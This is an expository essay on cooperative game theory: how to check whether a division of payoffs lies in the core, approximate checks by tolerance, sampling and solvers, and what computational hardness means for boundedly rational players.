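A game is simple if every coalition is worth either 0 (losing) or 1 (winning) and adding players never turns a winning coalition into a losing one. Checking an agreement in a simple game is easy, even when every player's contribution depends on everyone else's. Igarashi, Izsak and Elkind (2018) recall in *Cooperative Games with Bounded Dependency Degree* that the core of a simple game is non-empty exactly when there is a veto player, meaning a player who belongs to every winning coalition.

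To find the veto players, we remove each player in turn from the grand coalition and check whether the others still win. If they lose, every smaller coalition without that player loses too, so the player has a veto. This requires calculating the worth of one coalition per player. The earlier test for weighted majority games does this by adding up the votes of all parties but one.

An imputation is then in the core if and only if it gives nothing to players without a veto. If the others can win without player i, they must receive the whole 1 between them, which leaves nothing for i. Conversely, every winning coalition contains all the veto players, so it receives the whole 1 if that amount is divided among them alone.

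Suppose a payment needs the approval of the treasurer, the auditor and any one of three clerks. If the treasurer and the auditor divide all the gains between them, the agreement is stable whatever their shares. If they get 0.35 each and the clerks get 0.1 each, the agreement is unstable, because the treasurer, the auditor and one clerk together receive 0.8 but could approve the payment without the other two clerks and share the full gain of 1.

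The test applies only to a single project that either succeeds or fails. Each of the broker's jobs in Conitzer and Sandholm's construction is a simple game in which the broker has a veto, but adding many such jobs together produces a game in which finding a blocking coalition means solving the vertex cover problem.

### What helps in spanning tree games

In spanning tree games, where players share the cost of connecting to a source, Bird's rule quickly finds one stable way to divide the cost, but it is hard to check whether other divisions are stable. Dvořák and colleagues examined which features of the network or the division make the check easier. They looked for methods whose running time is exponential only in some number that is small in practice, such as the network's treewidth.

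The check is easiest when the possible links form a tree. Suppose the source has a single link, to a, which costs 4. Player a has a link to b costing 3 and a link to c costing 2. The whole network costs 9, and the proposed payments are 3 for a, 5 for b and 1 for c. We start from the ends of the tree. Player b pays 2 more than its link costs, so b brings a surplus of 2 to any coalition that contains a. Player c pays less than its link costs, so a coalition does better without c. Together a and b pay 8, which is 1 more than their links cost, so they block the division. On a larger tree, the same procedure passes surpluses inwards to the source in linear time.

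A network with a few redundant links is almost as easy to check. If it has f more links than a tree would need, the method can remove dead ends and shorten long chains until at most 12f nodes are left, without changing the answer. For example, a network of 1,000 households with five redundant links shrinks to at most 60 nodes.

Treewidth helps here too. A coalition must build a connected network that reaches the source, so the table has to record which players in a bag are already connected to one another, in addition to which have joined. For treewidth k, the running time grows like k^O(k), where the exponent is proportional to k, instead of like 2^k.

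The checking time also depends on the number of players who pay anything. Dvořák and colleagues call these players the support of the division. For every group of payers who might leave together, the method finds the cheapest way to connect them to the source, using non-payers as free intermediate stops. With p payers, the total time grows only slightly faster than 3^p. For ten payers, 3^p is about 59,000, even if the network has hundreds of other members. This would suit a project where a few large sponsors cover the cost and everybody else connects for free.

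Checking is also faster when players hold interchangeable positions in the network. Suppose the players fall into d classes, and members of the same class have links to the same places at the same costs. The smallest possible d is the network's signed neighbourhood diversity. The method tries all 2^d choices of which classes take part. For each choice, it picks the highest payer from each chosen class, connects these representatives as cheaply as possible, and then adds anyone else from those classes who pays more than their cheapest link would cost. With 200 households in eight classes, it tries at most 256 choices.

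The link costs have to match. Ignoring them would make the classes useless, because in any network, adding links too expensive for anyone to use would connect every player directly to every other.

A similar idea works in other games when the players are interchangeable. Ieong and Shoham suggested extending MC-nets with classes of identical agents. If a coalition's worth depends only on how many members it has from each class, then for each combination of counts we need to check only the coalition made up of the lowest-paid members of each class. With 40 players of one type and 30 each of two others, there are 41 × 31 × 31 = 39,401 combinations, including the empty one.

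Dvořák and colleagues proved that the check is still hard for spanning tree networks in which no player has more than three links. We can replace a player who has many links with a small tree of extra players joined by free links, so that each has at most three. This changes neither the total cost nor whether a blocking coalition exists.

A network is planar if we can draw it without any links crossing, as with many road networks. The check is also hard for two kinds of nearly planar networks, those in which each link crosses at most one other and those that become planar after we remove two nodes. For planar networks, the check has been proved hard only for payments that do not add up to the cost of the whole network. Dvořák and colleagues expect it to be hard for imputations too, whose payments do add up to that cost, but this is still an open question. None of these hardness proofs relies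 on the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

### Why it is not enough to have few partners

Igarashi and colleagues studied whether an agreement is easy to check when each player depends on only a few others. In their terms, player i depends on player j if the presence of j can change how much i adds to some coalition. The dependency degree of a game is the largest number of others that any player depends on. In a graph game, a player depends on the players with whom it shares an edge of non-zero weight.

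If the dependency degree is at most 2, the largest excess can be found in polynomial time, because the dependencies form separate chains and rings, whose treewidth is at most 2. But with a dependency degree of 7, finding the largest excess is NP-hard, even if each player has only one partner whose presence ever makes that player more useful.

The proof uses the independent set problem, which is the problem of finding a large set of nodes in a graph such that no two are joined by an edge. It remains NP-hard when every node has exactly three neighbours. Each node becomes a pair of players who earn 3 together and receive 1 each under the agreement, so a pair gains 1 by leaving. Whenever two neighbouring pairs leave together, their combined gain falls by 1, which cancels the gain from one pair. The most that the players can gain by leaving is therefore the size of the largest independent set.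 Each player depends on only seven others, namely a partner and the six players in the three neighbouring pairs.

Adding one more pair of players makes the total payments equal v(N). This pair can earn n/2, where n is the number of nodes in the graph, but receives nothing. The pair blocks the division on its own, so it is easy to see that the agreement is unstable, but finding out how much a coalition could gain is hard. The result therefore does not settle whether core membership itself is hard when the dependency degree is small.

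Simple games are again an exception, because every winning coalition with no unnecessary members consists of players who all make one another more useful. If each player has at most p such partners, the search for the largest excess only has to cover coalitions made up of one player and any of that player's partners. There are at most 2^p of these per player, or about 100,000 in total for 100 players with ten partners each.

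Few partners per player and small treewidth are different conditions. A coordinator who works with 99 people has 99 partners, but if those people do not work with one another, the treewidth is 1. In a square grid of 10,000 agents, each agent works with at most four neighbours, but the treewidth is 100. The table for a single bag would then have 2^100 entries, far too many to compute. If some interactions in such a grid are harmful, the flow method cannot be used either.

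## What can be verified when an exact check takes too long?

A group that cannot check every coalition can accept a weaker guarantee. It might ignore small gains, test a random sample of coalitions, run a solver for as long as its resources allow, or ask other people to look for a coalition that would leave.

### Ignoring small gains

Leaving usually costs something, such as new contracts or lost time, so a coalition may stay even if it could earn slightly more elsewhere. The ε-core allows for this. It is the set of imputations under which no coalition could gain more than ε by leaving:

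x(S) ≥ v(S) − ε for every coalition S.

When ε = 0, the imputations that satisfy the condition form the core. If a game has any imputations, some of them satisfy the condition once ε is large enough. The smallest such ε is the game's least core value, and the imputations that satisfy the condition at that value form the least core.

In the three-player game worth 42, the division (4, 14, 24) gives every pair 2 less than it could get on its own. The pairs' shortfalls add up to 6 under any division, so at least one pair is always short by 2 or more, and the least core value is 2. The core is therefore empty, but if a pair faced a penalty of more than 2 for leaving, nobody would have a reason to leave under this division.

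### Paying the group to stay together

An outsider who wants the players to keep working together can also add money. *The Cost of Stability in Coalitional Games* (Bachrach, Elkind and colleagues, 2009) studies a subsidy that the players receive only if all of them stay. The cost of stability is the smallest subsidy that gives the game a non-empty core. In the game worth 42, it is 3, because the players need 45 to satisfy all the pairs.

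The subsidy can be large compared with what the players earn. In Serrano's parliament, a winning coalition earns 1. The large party can win with any two of the five small parties, and any four small parties can win without it. The smallest stable payments are ½ for the large party and ¼ for each small one, for a total of 1.75. The subsidy is therefore 0.75, or three quarters of what a winning coalition earns.

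For superadditive games, in which separate coalitions never lose by merging, Bachrach and colleagues proved that the subsidy is at most (√n − 1) × v(N), or nine times the group's earnings for 100 players. The proof uses the timetables from the Bondareva–Shapley condition, in which each player splits one unit of time among coalitions. The players need as much money in total as the best timetable earns. Coalitions with no member in common can merge without loss, so we can assume that every two coalitions in the timetable overlap. If one of them has at most √n members, every other coalition shares a member with it, and each of those members has only one unit of time, so the total running time is at most √n units. If all of them have more than √n members, each unit of running time uses more than √n of the n units of player time available, so the total running time is again below √n. No coalition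 earns more than v(N) per unit of time, so the best timetable earns at most √n × v(N). The group earns v(N) itself, and the subsidy covers the rest.

Some games come close to this limit. Suppose seven players can form seven trios, any two of which share exactly one player, and each trio can do a job worth 1. Because any two trios overlap, all seven players together can do only one job. For the agreement to be stable, every trio must receive at least 1. Each player belongs to three trios, so the payments must add up to at least 7/3. The subsidy must therefore be at least 1⅓ times what the players earn.

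### A tolerance does not make the check easy

Deng and Papadimitriou proved that deciding whether an imputation lies outside the ε-core of a graph game is NP-complete, as it is for the core. The same holds if the tolerance is ε per member instead of ε for the whole coalition.

A change of units shows why a fixed tolerance cannot help. Suppose all the weights in a graph game are whole numbers and the players propose the Shapley value. All payments are then multiples of ½, so a blocking coalition gains at least ½. If we multiply every weight and payment by 100, it gains at least 50. A fast method that reliably detected gains above 10 would find it, and would therefore solve the original problem exactly. (This argument does not cover a tolerance set as a percentage of the total, because the percentage grows along with the weights.)

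Deng and Papadimitriou also proved that the Shapley value of a graph game makes the largest excess as small as possible. Agents in such a game can therefore find a division in the least core with a few sums, but they have no efficient general method for calculating the most any coalition could gain by leaving.

### Voting games with small numbers

In weighted voting games, allowing a tolerance makes the check harder. A division of the payoff is in the core exactly when it gives nothing to players without a veto, which is easy to test. With a tolerance, we have to search for the coalition that has enough votes to win and receives the smallest total payoff.

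*On the computational complexity of weighted voting games* (Elkind, Goldberg and colleagues, 2009) proves that it is hard to compute the least core value, which is the smallest limit that any division of the benefit can place on what a coalition could gain by leaving. The proof is a reduction from the problem of splitting a list of numbers into two parts with equal sums. It turns the list into a voting game whose least core value is two thirds if the list splits evenly and lower if it does not. For the list 1, 2, 3, three players have those numbers of votes, a fourth has 3 votes, and 3 votes win. The list splits into 1 + 2 and 3, so three coalitions with no shared members can each win. One of them receives at most a third of the benefit, so it could gain at least two thirds by leaving. The list 2, 2, 2 has the same sum but does not split evenly. Giving 0.2 of the benefit to each of the first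 three players and 0.4 to the fourth then leaves every winning coalition with at least 0.4, so none can gain more than 0.6.

The exact check is difficult only when the vote counts are large. When they are small, we can add the players one at a time and record the smallest total payment to a group with each possible number of votes. Elkind and colleagues give an example with five players who have 2, 2, 2, 3 and 3 votes, where a group needs 6 votes to win. One way to divide a total payment of 1 is to give 1/6 to each player with 2 votes and 1/4 to each player with 3 votes.

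| Votes | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest payment | 1/6 | 1/4 | 1/3 | 5/12 | 1/2 | 7/12 | 2/3 | 3/4 | 5/6 | 1 |

The lowest total payoff to any coalition with at least 6 votes is ½, so no coalition can gain more than ½. No other division makes this maximum gain smaller, because the three players with 2 votes each form one winning coalition and the other two players form another.

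With 100 parties and 10,000 votes in total, this method fills in a table of about a million entries. If the votes are 30-digit numbers, the table is far too long. Rounding the payments avoids this problem. Once every payment is a multiple of some small unit, the table can record the largest number of votes for each total payment, so its length no longer depends on the size of the vote counts. Bachrach and colleagues use this to find, in polynomial time, a subsidy that stabilises the game and is at most 1% (or any other chosen percentage) above the minimum. Elkind and colleagues have a similar scheme for the least core value. *Pseudo Polynomial Size LP Formulation for Calculating the Least Core Value* (2021) describes a single linear program that finds a division in the least core within a few seconds for voting games of practical size.

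### Checking a random sample

A group can also check a random sample of coalitions. Suppose it checks 300 and none of them blocks. If 1% or more of all coalitions blocked, the chance of finding none in the sample would be at most 0.99^300, or about 5%. The group can therefore be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of coalitions block, however many players there are.

Balcan, Procaccia and Zick (2015), in *Learning Cooperative Games*, use samples to find a division as well as to test one. Their example is a department head who wants to divide bonuses but knows the past results of only some groups of employees. Their linear program finds the smallest total payment that gives every sampled coalition at least its worth. They call a division probably stable if a coalition drawn from the same distribution as the sample is unlikely to block it.

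The guarantee is useful only if the total payment is as small as possible. *A Learning Framework for Distribution-Based Game-Theoretic Solution Concepts* (2019) notes that paying everyone an arbitrarily large amount would stabilise any game. The linear program includes only some of the coalitions' inequalities, so its minimum total can't exceed the smallest total that satisfies all of them. If the core is non-empty, the payments therefore add up to at most v(N).

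The calculation with 300 coalitions does not apply here, because the method chooses a division to fit the sample, and a division could fit the sample while failing elsewhere. Balkanski, Syed and Vassilvitskii (2017), in *Statistical Cost Sharing*, give a bound that takes this into account. For any game with a non-empty core,

O((n + log(1/Δ)) / δ²)

samples are enough to ensure, with probability at least 1 − Δ, that at most a fraction δ of coalitions block the division. The O means "up to a constant factor". With 100 players, δ = 1% and Δ = 5%, the formula gives about a million samples times that constant, out of about 10^30 coalitions.

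The argument depends on how many ways divisions can sort a sample of coalitions into those they satisfy and those that block them. There are infinitely many divisions, but each consists of only n numbers and the test is linear in them, so the number of different results on m sampled coalitions grows only like a power of m, with an exponent of about n. The chance that a particular bad division passes the whole sample shrinks exponentially as m grows. Once m is large enough compared with n, it is therefore unlikely that any bad division passes.

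### Coalitions that a sample misses

Deviating groups do not form at random, so a random sample of coalitions can miss them. If each of 100 players joins a sampled coalition with probability ½, more than 99% of the sampled coalitions have between 35 and 65 members. Only 4,950 of the roughly 10^30 possible coalitions are pairs, so the sample will almost certainly contain none. Yet two players can easily notice that they would do better as a pair, and they need nobody else's consent to leave.

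Balkanski and colleagues constructed a game in which samples fail to reveal even a large blocking coalition. In a version with numbers, a service has 100,000 users in ten groups of 10,000. Each user costs 1 to serve, except that the members of one group have a discount and never cost more than 5,500 together. A random coalition contains about 5,000 members of that group, and practically never as many as 5,500, so practically every sampled coalition costs exactly 1 per member, whichever group has the discount.

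The total cost is 95,500, so some group has to pay at least 9,550. The samples can't rule out that this is the group with the discount, which could serve itself for 5,500. If everyone pays 0.955, almost every random coalition is satisfied, but the members of this group pay about 74% more than they would alone, and they probably know about their discount. The core of this game is never empty, so the problem comes entirely from the sampling. Balkanski and colleagues proved that no method using such samples can guarantee that every coalition pays less than about twice its own cost.

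Sampling coalitions from a different distribution can help. A group worried about small coalitions can check all the pairs and trios, which takes only 166,650 comparisons for 100 players, and sample the larger coalitions. It can also sample more often from players who already work together. Balcan and colleagues assume that the coalitions observed in the past are a good guide to those that will form later, and note that if all the observed coalitions were pairs, the resulting division is likely to be stable against pairs. But players who leave because of a new agreement may form a group that has never worked together.

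### The sampled least core

Yan and Procaccia (2021), in *If You Like Shapley Then You'll Love the Core*, extended the sampling guarantee to games with an empty core. They wanted to divide credit for a machine-learning model's accuracy among its data or input features. When the players are features, a coalition's worth is the accuracy of a model trained on those features alone.

Their linear program finds the smallest ε that works for the sampled coalitions. This ε can't exceed the true least core value, since a sample imposes fewer conditions than the full list. With the same number of samples as in Balkanski and colleagues' bound, probably at most a fraction δ of coalitions could gain more than the true least core value under the resulting division. If the group also accepts a small extra tolerance, the number of samples need only grow with the logarithm of the number of players. By contrast,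 even approximating the nucleolus can require the worths of at least about 2^(n/3) coalitions, or about ten billion for 100 players.

Yan and Procaccia ran tests on three datasets with 10 to 14 features, where they could calculate the worth of every coalition for comparison. Divisions based on a small fraction of the coalitions satisfied nearly all of them. Benmerzoug and de Benito Delgado (2023), in *[Re] If you like Shapley, then you’ll love the core* repeated the experiments and concluded that the method is hard to apply because its results depend heavily on the machine-learning problem.

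A coalition can gain more than the ε computed from a sample. In the game worth 42, suppose the sample contains only the pairs ab and bc. The division (0, 20, 22) gives both pairs at least their worth, so the linear program can return ε = 0. But a and c together receive 22 and could earn 30, a gain of 8, which is four times the true least core value.

Missing a few coalitions matters less when the players are input features, because features can't leave. *Seeing Through Distractions*, a 2026 paper on attribution, includes each player in a sampled coalition with probability ½, as in the example with 100 players. This sampling is reasonable for measuring contributions but poor for finding two agents that would leave the agreement together.

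For very large samples, even the linear program becomes slow. *Approximating the Core via Iterative Coalition Sampling* (Gemp, Mao and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that repeatedly corrects one division instead. In the earlier game worth 42, with a tolerance of 2, the method might start from (14, 14, 14). Players b and c together receive 28 but need at least 38, so each gets 5 more. The payments now add up to 52, so each of the three players gives back a third of the extra 10, which leaves about (10.7, 15.7, 15.7). The method then moves on to the next coalition. If the ε-core is non-empty, the corrections converge to a division in it. When the method samples coalitions instead of going through them all, the guaranteed rate is slow, and halving the remaining shortfall can take 16 times as many steps.

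### Searching with a solver

Sampling ignores what makes a coalition likely to block. An integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers, can look directly for the coalition with the largest excess. For a graph game, let z(i) be 1 if player i leaves and 0 if not, and let y(i,j) be 1 if both i and j leave. The program is to maximise

Σ w(i,j)·y(i,j) − Σ x(i)·z(i),

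where w(i,j) is the weight of the edge between i and j. The constraints y(i,j) ≤ z(i), y(i,j) ≤ z(j) and y(i,j) ≥ z(i) + z(j) − 1 make sure that an edge counts exactly when both its ends leave. With 100 players there are at most 5,050 variables.

The same approach works when each worth is itself the answer to an optimisation problem. Take the three towns with 6 million each that need 10 million for a pumping station worth 1, and suppose a subsidy of ½ allows each town to receive ½. To look for a blocking coalition, we maximise

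y − ½(z(1) + z(2) + z(3)), subject to 10y ≤ 6(z(1) + z(2) + z(3)),

where y is the number of stations. The program chooses the towns and their plan together, so nobody has to calculate each coalition's worth first. Two towns can buy one station and already receive 1 between them, so they gain nothing. All three can still buy only one station, and they receive 1.5. The maximum is 0, which means that no coalition blocks. Lee and colleagues proved that this single program gives the right answer for the whole class of resource-pooling games they study.

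Solvers usually track the value of the best solution found so far and an upper bound on the value of any solution, which they get from easier versions of the problem. If the towns could buy fractions of a station, for example, the maximum gain would be 1.8 − 1.5 = 0.3. A solver that ran out of time at this point would not have found a blocking coalition or proved that the division is stable, but it would have proved that no coalition can gain more than 0.3. The division is therefore in the ε-core for ε = 0.3.

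A solver that times out can still give the group a useful guarantee if it records an upper bound on how much players could gain by deviating. Running for ten hours without finding a profitable deviation guarantees nothing by itself. If the bound still allows gains the players would care about, the result is inconclusive.

### Adding one inequality at a time

The same search can help find a stable division. As in the method for games with small treewidth, each blocking coalition adds an inequality that the next attempt must satisfy, but here the solver finds the coalition. In the game worth 42, this might go as follows.

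| Division | Largest excess | Inequality to add |
|---|---|---|
| (14, 14, 14) | 12, for b and c | x(b) + x(c) ≥ 40 |
| (2, 20, 20) | 8, for a and c | x(a) + x(c) ≥ 30 |
| (2, 12, 28) | 6, for a and b | x(a) + x(b) ≥ 20 |

No division of 42 satisfies all three inequalities, so the three pairs prove that the core is empty. If the solver had found no coalition with a positive excess, the current division would have been in the core. Either answer is conclusive, and the method often needs only a tiny part of the full list. In the worst case it may still need exponentially many rounds, and each round involves a hard search.

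Lee and colleagues tested this approach on games in which players pool their budgets to choose from 50 items. Their method searches for the most valuable way to divide the players into separate coalitions so that no group within a coalition would gain by leaving it. They compared full pooling with a restricted version that halves the limit on a coalition's use of any shared item. These are the results for their best-performing configuration, on a 24-core desktop computer.

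| Players | Restricted pooling | Full pooling |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Solved in 17 seconds | Solved in 13 seconds |
| 14 | Solved in 72 seconds | Solved in 172 seconds |
| 16 | Solved in 74 seconds | Solved in about 1,800 seconds |
| 20 | Within 0.12% after 1,800 seconds | Within 0.02% after 1,800 seconds |
| 30 | Within 0.94% after 3,600 seconds | Within 0.05% after 3,600 seconds |

With 30 players and restricted pooling, the method calculated only 766 of about a billion coalition worths. Lee and colleagues estimate that an exhaustive search would take more than 25 years. They verified that every arrangement behind this table is stable, so the percentages measure only how much more valuable the best stable arrangement could be. If the check of a possible coalition timed out while the method was preparing its starting arrangement, the method treated that coalition as unstable.

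But these runs checked separate agreements within coalitions, not one agreement among all 30 players. The players ended up in 17 coalitions under restricted pooling and six under full pooling, so the average coalition had no more than five members. This kind of stability does not rule out that players from different coalitions could still gain by joining forces. There was also only one test game for each combination of size and pooling rule.

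In tests, Lee and colleagues calculated the Shapley value for 146 coalitions of two or more players. It was outside the core in 28 of them, but every shortfall was below 0.24% of the coalition's worth, so a small penalty for leaving would have made all of these divisions stable.

### Accepting only divisions that are certainly stable

Sampling can accept an unstable division. *A Linear Programming Approach to Estimate the Core in Cooperative Games* (Camacho, Gonçalves-Dosantos and Sánchez-Soriano, 2025) proposes a method that can reject a stable division but does not accept an unstable one. The method keeps all the inequalities and maximises a randomly weighted sum of the payments, which gives a corner of the core. Many repetitions produce a collection of corners, and every weighted average of them is stable because the core is convex.

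In the convex game where three players together earn 72, suppose the method has found only the corners (20, 0, 52) and (30, 42, 0). It accepts their average, (25, 21, 26). The Shapley value, (19, 24, 29), is also stable, but the method rejects it because it gives player a less than either corner does. Finding more corners would reduce such mistakes.

Testing a new division is quick once the corners are known. Finding the corners takes much longer, because each linear program includes an inequality for every coalition, and the method assumes that every coalition's worth is available. The method suits a group that has few enough players to find the corners once and expects to consider many proposals for the same game.

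### An open challenge

A group can also publish its proposed division and a description of the game, and let anyone name a blocking coalition. Checking a named coalition takes a single comparison between its worth and what it receives, so the group can accept challenges from anyone. If the coalition's worth is hard to calculate, the challenger can attach a plan that would earn the coalition more than it receives.

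An open challenge can use knowledge that a random sample would miss. Two players may have noticed that they work unusually well together, and a challenger with a good solver can run searches that the group could not. One valid challenge proves that the agreement is unstable. If the core is empty, though, every revised division is open to a new challenge, so the group has to set a tolerance and accept only challenges that exceed it. In the game worth 42, the challenges would never end if the tolerance were below 2.

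The challengers' silence is much weaker evidence, and its strength depends on how likely they were to find a blocking coalition if there was one. Suppose the group initially thinks its agreement has a 50% chance of being unstable. If challengers would find an existing blocking coalition 90% of the time, their silence lowers that probability to about 9%. If they would find one only 10% of the time, it falls to about 47%.

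The group rarely knows which of these figures is closer to the truth. Unless P = NP, no efficient method finds a blocking coalition in every unstable graph game, so in some of these games every challenger could search competently and still fail. One way to estimate the challengers' success rate is to publish some test divisions that deliberately underpay a secretly chosen coalition and count how often somebody finds it. The estimate is useful only if the planted coalitions are about as hard to find as real ones.

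Challengers also need a reason to report a blocking coalition. Its members may prefer to leave the agreement without warning, or to keep their plan as a threat for later negotiations. Players outside the coalition may have noticed the problem too, but correcting it would reduce their own payments. A reward can attract challengers with no stake in the agreement, but it does little to persuade a coalition that expects to gain more by keeping its plan secret.

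## What does this hardness mean for players with limited computing power?

Economists use the core to predict which agreements will last and to advise groups on which ones to sign. If players cannot practically tell whether an agreement is in the core, it is unclear how the core could describe what they do. Deng and Papadimitriou raised this objection in the paper where they proved that this check is hard.

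### The argument from bounded rationality

Standard economic models assume that people choose the best available option, however much calculation that takes. The economist Herbert Simon argued that real decision-makers have too little time and information for this. Deng and Papadimitriou adopt his hypothesis of bounded rationality, which holds that realistic economic agents cannot use unlimited resources for reasoning, and propose computational complexity as a way to make the limit precise.

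Game theorists offer concepts such as the core as a basis for decisions, for example whether to accept a proposed division. Players cannot base a decision on a concept if doing so takes more computation than any realistic player can perform. In graph games, this rules out the core unless P = NP, because checking whether a division is in the core is coNP-complete. Players can still use the Shapley value, which they can compute with a few sums.

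Deng and Papadimitriou also argue that a standard of fairness is unfair if applying it takes a supercomputer. A player who cannot check whether a division meets the standard has to trust someone else's answer.

This second argument is harder to answer than the first, because an agreement can be stable without anybody knowing that it is. If no coalition could gain by leaving, no coalition will find a profitable way to leave, whatever its members compute. Agents might still leave by mistake. In the first game with four agents, the equal division gives a and b a total of 6, and they could earn only 5 as a pair. If they believe they could earn 7, they may leave and lose 1. But anyone can correct this mistake by looking up the weight of one edge. Players with little computing power can therefore test any particular plan to leave, even if they cannot test all of them.

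Limits on reasoning can also make cooperation last longer. Deng and Papadimitriou cite a 1985 result by Abraham Neyman about the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. If they play a known number of rounds, perfectly rational players betray each other from the start. Each expects betrayal in the last round, so neither has a reason to cooperate in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Neyman proved that cooperation can survive if the players' strategies are too simple to count the rounds.

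### Worst cases and actual games

A coNP-completeness result concerns the hardest games of a given kind, and the players in an actual agreement may face a much easier one. Twenty players form about a million coalitions, which a computer that tests a billion a second can check in a millisecond. A larger group may also be easy to check, because it has no harmful interactions or its network has small treewidth. Satisfiability is NP-complete too, yet programs called SAT solvers quickly solve many of the formulas engineers give them. *getting some algorithmic sat isfaction* (2024), a blog post about solving such problems, recommends following computational chemists, who keep both slow, accurate methods and fast, approximate ones at hand. Players could likewise keep both an exact check and a faster one based on sampling.

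The line between polynomial and exponential time is also only a rough guide to what players can do. *Galactus the Devourer* (Recht, 2026) traces it to Jack Edmonds, who in 1965 used the word "good" for algorithms that avoid trying every possibility. Edmonds warned against making this a rigid criterion, because some useful algorithms would not meet it. At a billion steps a second, a polynomial check that takes n^10 steps for n players would need about 3,000 years for 100 players, while an exponential exhaustive search would need about one second for 30 players.

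Deng and Papadimitriou accept that their results are informative only if graph games are representative of the games that people play. The results are reversed in weighted majority games, where the core is easy to check and the Shapley value is hard to compute. The test can therefore show only that the core is a poor concept for players who face certain games.

How often players face hard cases also depends on who writes the proposal. Someone who would profit from an unstable division has a reason to look for one whose blocking coalition is hard to find. The other players may not realise the case is hard until their solver has run for days without an answer.

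### Blocking coalitions that nobody finds

Players who cannot find a blocking coalition cannot form it. Let F be the set of coalitions that the players manage to find and evaluate. An agreement x then lasts if

x(S) ≥ v(S) for every coalition S in F.

Every agreement in the core meets this condition, but many others may too. In the three-player game worth 42, the core is empty. But if nobody thinks of pairing a with c, the division (0, 20, 22) lasts, because it gives each of the other two pairs at least its worth.

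With more players, a blocking coalition becomes easy to miss. Suppose there are 100 players and only one coalition, with 50 members, blocks their agreement. There are about 10^29 coalitions of that size. A computer that tests a billion of them a second, in random order, has about 3 chances in 10 trillion of finding the blocking one within a year.

Deng and Papadimitriou take the hardness of the check as a reason to doubt the core, but on this reply, the same hardness may explain why agreements outside the core survive. The players may even earn more in total as a result. In the game worth 42, they earn at most 40 if they split up, so by overlooking one pair they keep 2 units of income that they might lose with a more thorough search. But player a loses out under (0, 20, 22), receiving nothing while overlooking a partnership worth 30.

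NP-completeness is weak protection for such an agreement, because the group's game arises from its business and nobody chose it to be hard. Encryption also depends on problems that attackers cannot solve in time, but its designers choose problems and keys that they expect to be hard in almost every case.

### When one player gains computing power

Only one player has to find a blocking coalition, since the others can confirm it with a single comparison. Whether an agreement outside the core lasts therefore depends on the computing limits of the player best at searching, not on the others' limits.

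Under the division (2, 2, 4, 4), agents a and b receive 4 together but could earn 5 as a pair. If a discovers this, it can offer b 2.1 and keep 2.9. Agent b has a reason to accept even if a made the discovery with software that b could never afford. The other two agents received 8 under the agreement but can earn only 5 as a pair. The discovery therefore raises a's income by 0.9 and lowers the four agents' total from 12 to 10.

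The agreement in this example failed only because one player learned something that had been true all along. An agreement in the core cannot fail this way as long as the worths stay the same. So even if the core poorly predicts what limited players will do, it identifies the agreements that would survive any improvement in their ability to search.

How much a faster machine matters depends on the size of the group. Checking every coalition of 50 players takes about 13 days at a billion coalitions per second. A machine a thousand times faster takes 19 minutes, which could give its owner time to approach the other members before a deadline that a slower player would miss. For 100 players, even the faster machine would need 40 billion years. A better algorithm, or someone who notices structure that the others have missed, is a greater threat to an agreement among that many players than a faster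 machine is.

### Worths that depend on computation

So far the worths have been fixed numbers, and computation has mattered only for comparing them with the payments. But carriers that merge their deliveries have to plan their routes, and they may never find the best plan. How much they can earn together then depends on how well they compute.

Tuomas Sandholm and Victor Lesser (1997) built a theory around this in *Coalitions among Computationally Bounded Agents*. Each coalition has an optimisation problem to solve and pays for the computing time it uses. Its plan improves as the computation continues, so the coalition stops when further improvement would cost more than it saves. If C(S, r) is the cost of the plan that S has after r hours and p is the price of an hour, the worth of S is

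v(S) = −min over r of [C(S, r) + p·r].

The minus sign turns a cost into a worth. Suppose two carriers can each serve their own customers for 50 with negligible planning. The best joint plan costs 80, but their software takes eight hours to find it.

| Hours of computing | Cost of the joint plan | Total at 1 per hour | Total at 5 per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 110 | 110 | 110 |
| 1 | 100 | 101 | 105 |
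| 2 | 92 | 94 | 102 |
| 4 | 85 | 89 | 105 |
| 8 | 80 | 88 | 120 |

If computing costs 1 per hour, the carriers compute for eight hours and pay 88 in total, which is 12 less than the 100 their separate plans cost. They can merge and split the saving. If computing costs 5 per hour, joint planning costs them at least 102, so they are better off keeping their separate plans. Under a theory that assumes perfect rationality, they should merge at either price, because the theory counts only the 80 for the best joint plan and ignores the cost of computing it.

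Sandholm and Lesser's version of the core uses these worths and allows the players to work in several separate groups. An outcome specifies how the players split into groups and how they divide what the groups earn after paying for their computing. It is stable if the split earns as much as any other and no coalition receives less than it could earn with its own computing. At a price of 5, the stable outcome is for each carrier to work alone and pay 50. Sandholm and Lesser tested their theory on vehicle routing data from five real dispatch centres, with problems too large to solve exactly at the time.

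In this model, a gain in computing power can change the core itself. In the three-player game worth 45, where the pairs earn 20, 30 and 40, the only stable division is (5, 15, 25). Suppose a and b get better planning software that raises their worth as a pair from 20 to 22 but helps no other coalition. The three pairs, each working half the time, would now earn 46, which is more than the 45 all three players earn together, so the core would be empty. If the software also raised the worth of all three players together by at least 1, a stable division would still exist.

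The model drops the assumption that coalitions solve their own problems perfectly, which addresses one part of the objection from bounded rationality. But the stability condition still includes an inequality for every coalition, and finding each coalition's worth now takes a further calculation. The model also takes as given how good a plan each coalition will have after any amount of computing, which players may not know until they have tried.

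### Players who foresee further moves

A player who leaves an agreement may start a chain of other departures. The core doesn't account for this, since an agreement is in the core if no coalition can gain immediately by leaving. John Harsanyi and Michael Chwe criticised the core as too short-sighted, and Chwe proposed concepts for players who consider where a chain of moves will end. Zhan, Wu and colleagues (2013) analysed how hard these concepts are to apply in *On the Complexity of Undominated Core and Farsighted Solution Concepts*.

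The basic idea is indirect dominance. A division x indirectly dominates a division y if a chain of moves leads from y to x and every coalition that moves prefers x to the division in place when it moves. At each step, the new division must give the moving coalition no more than that coalition's worth.

In the game worth 45, the only division in the core is (5, 15, 25). Player a can leave, which takes the players to (0, 0, 45). Players a and b can then leave together for (10, 10, 25), which gives them exactly the 20 they can earn as a pair. Player a loses 5 in the first move but accepts this because a expects to end up with 10. So (10, 10, 25) indirectly dominates (5, 15, 25), although no coalition could have gained by leaving (5, 15, 25) directly.

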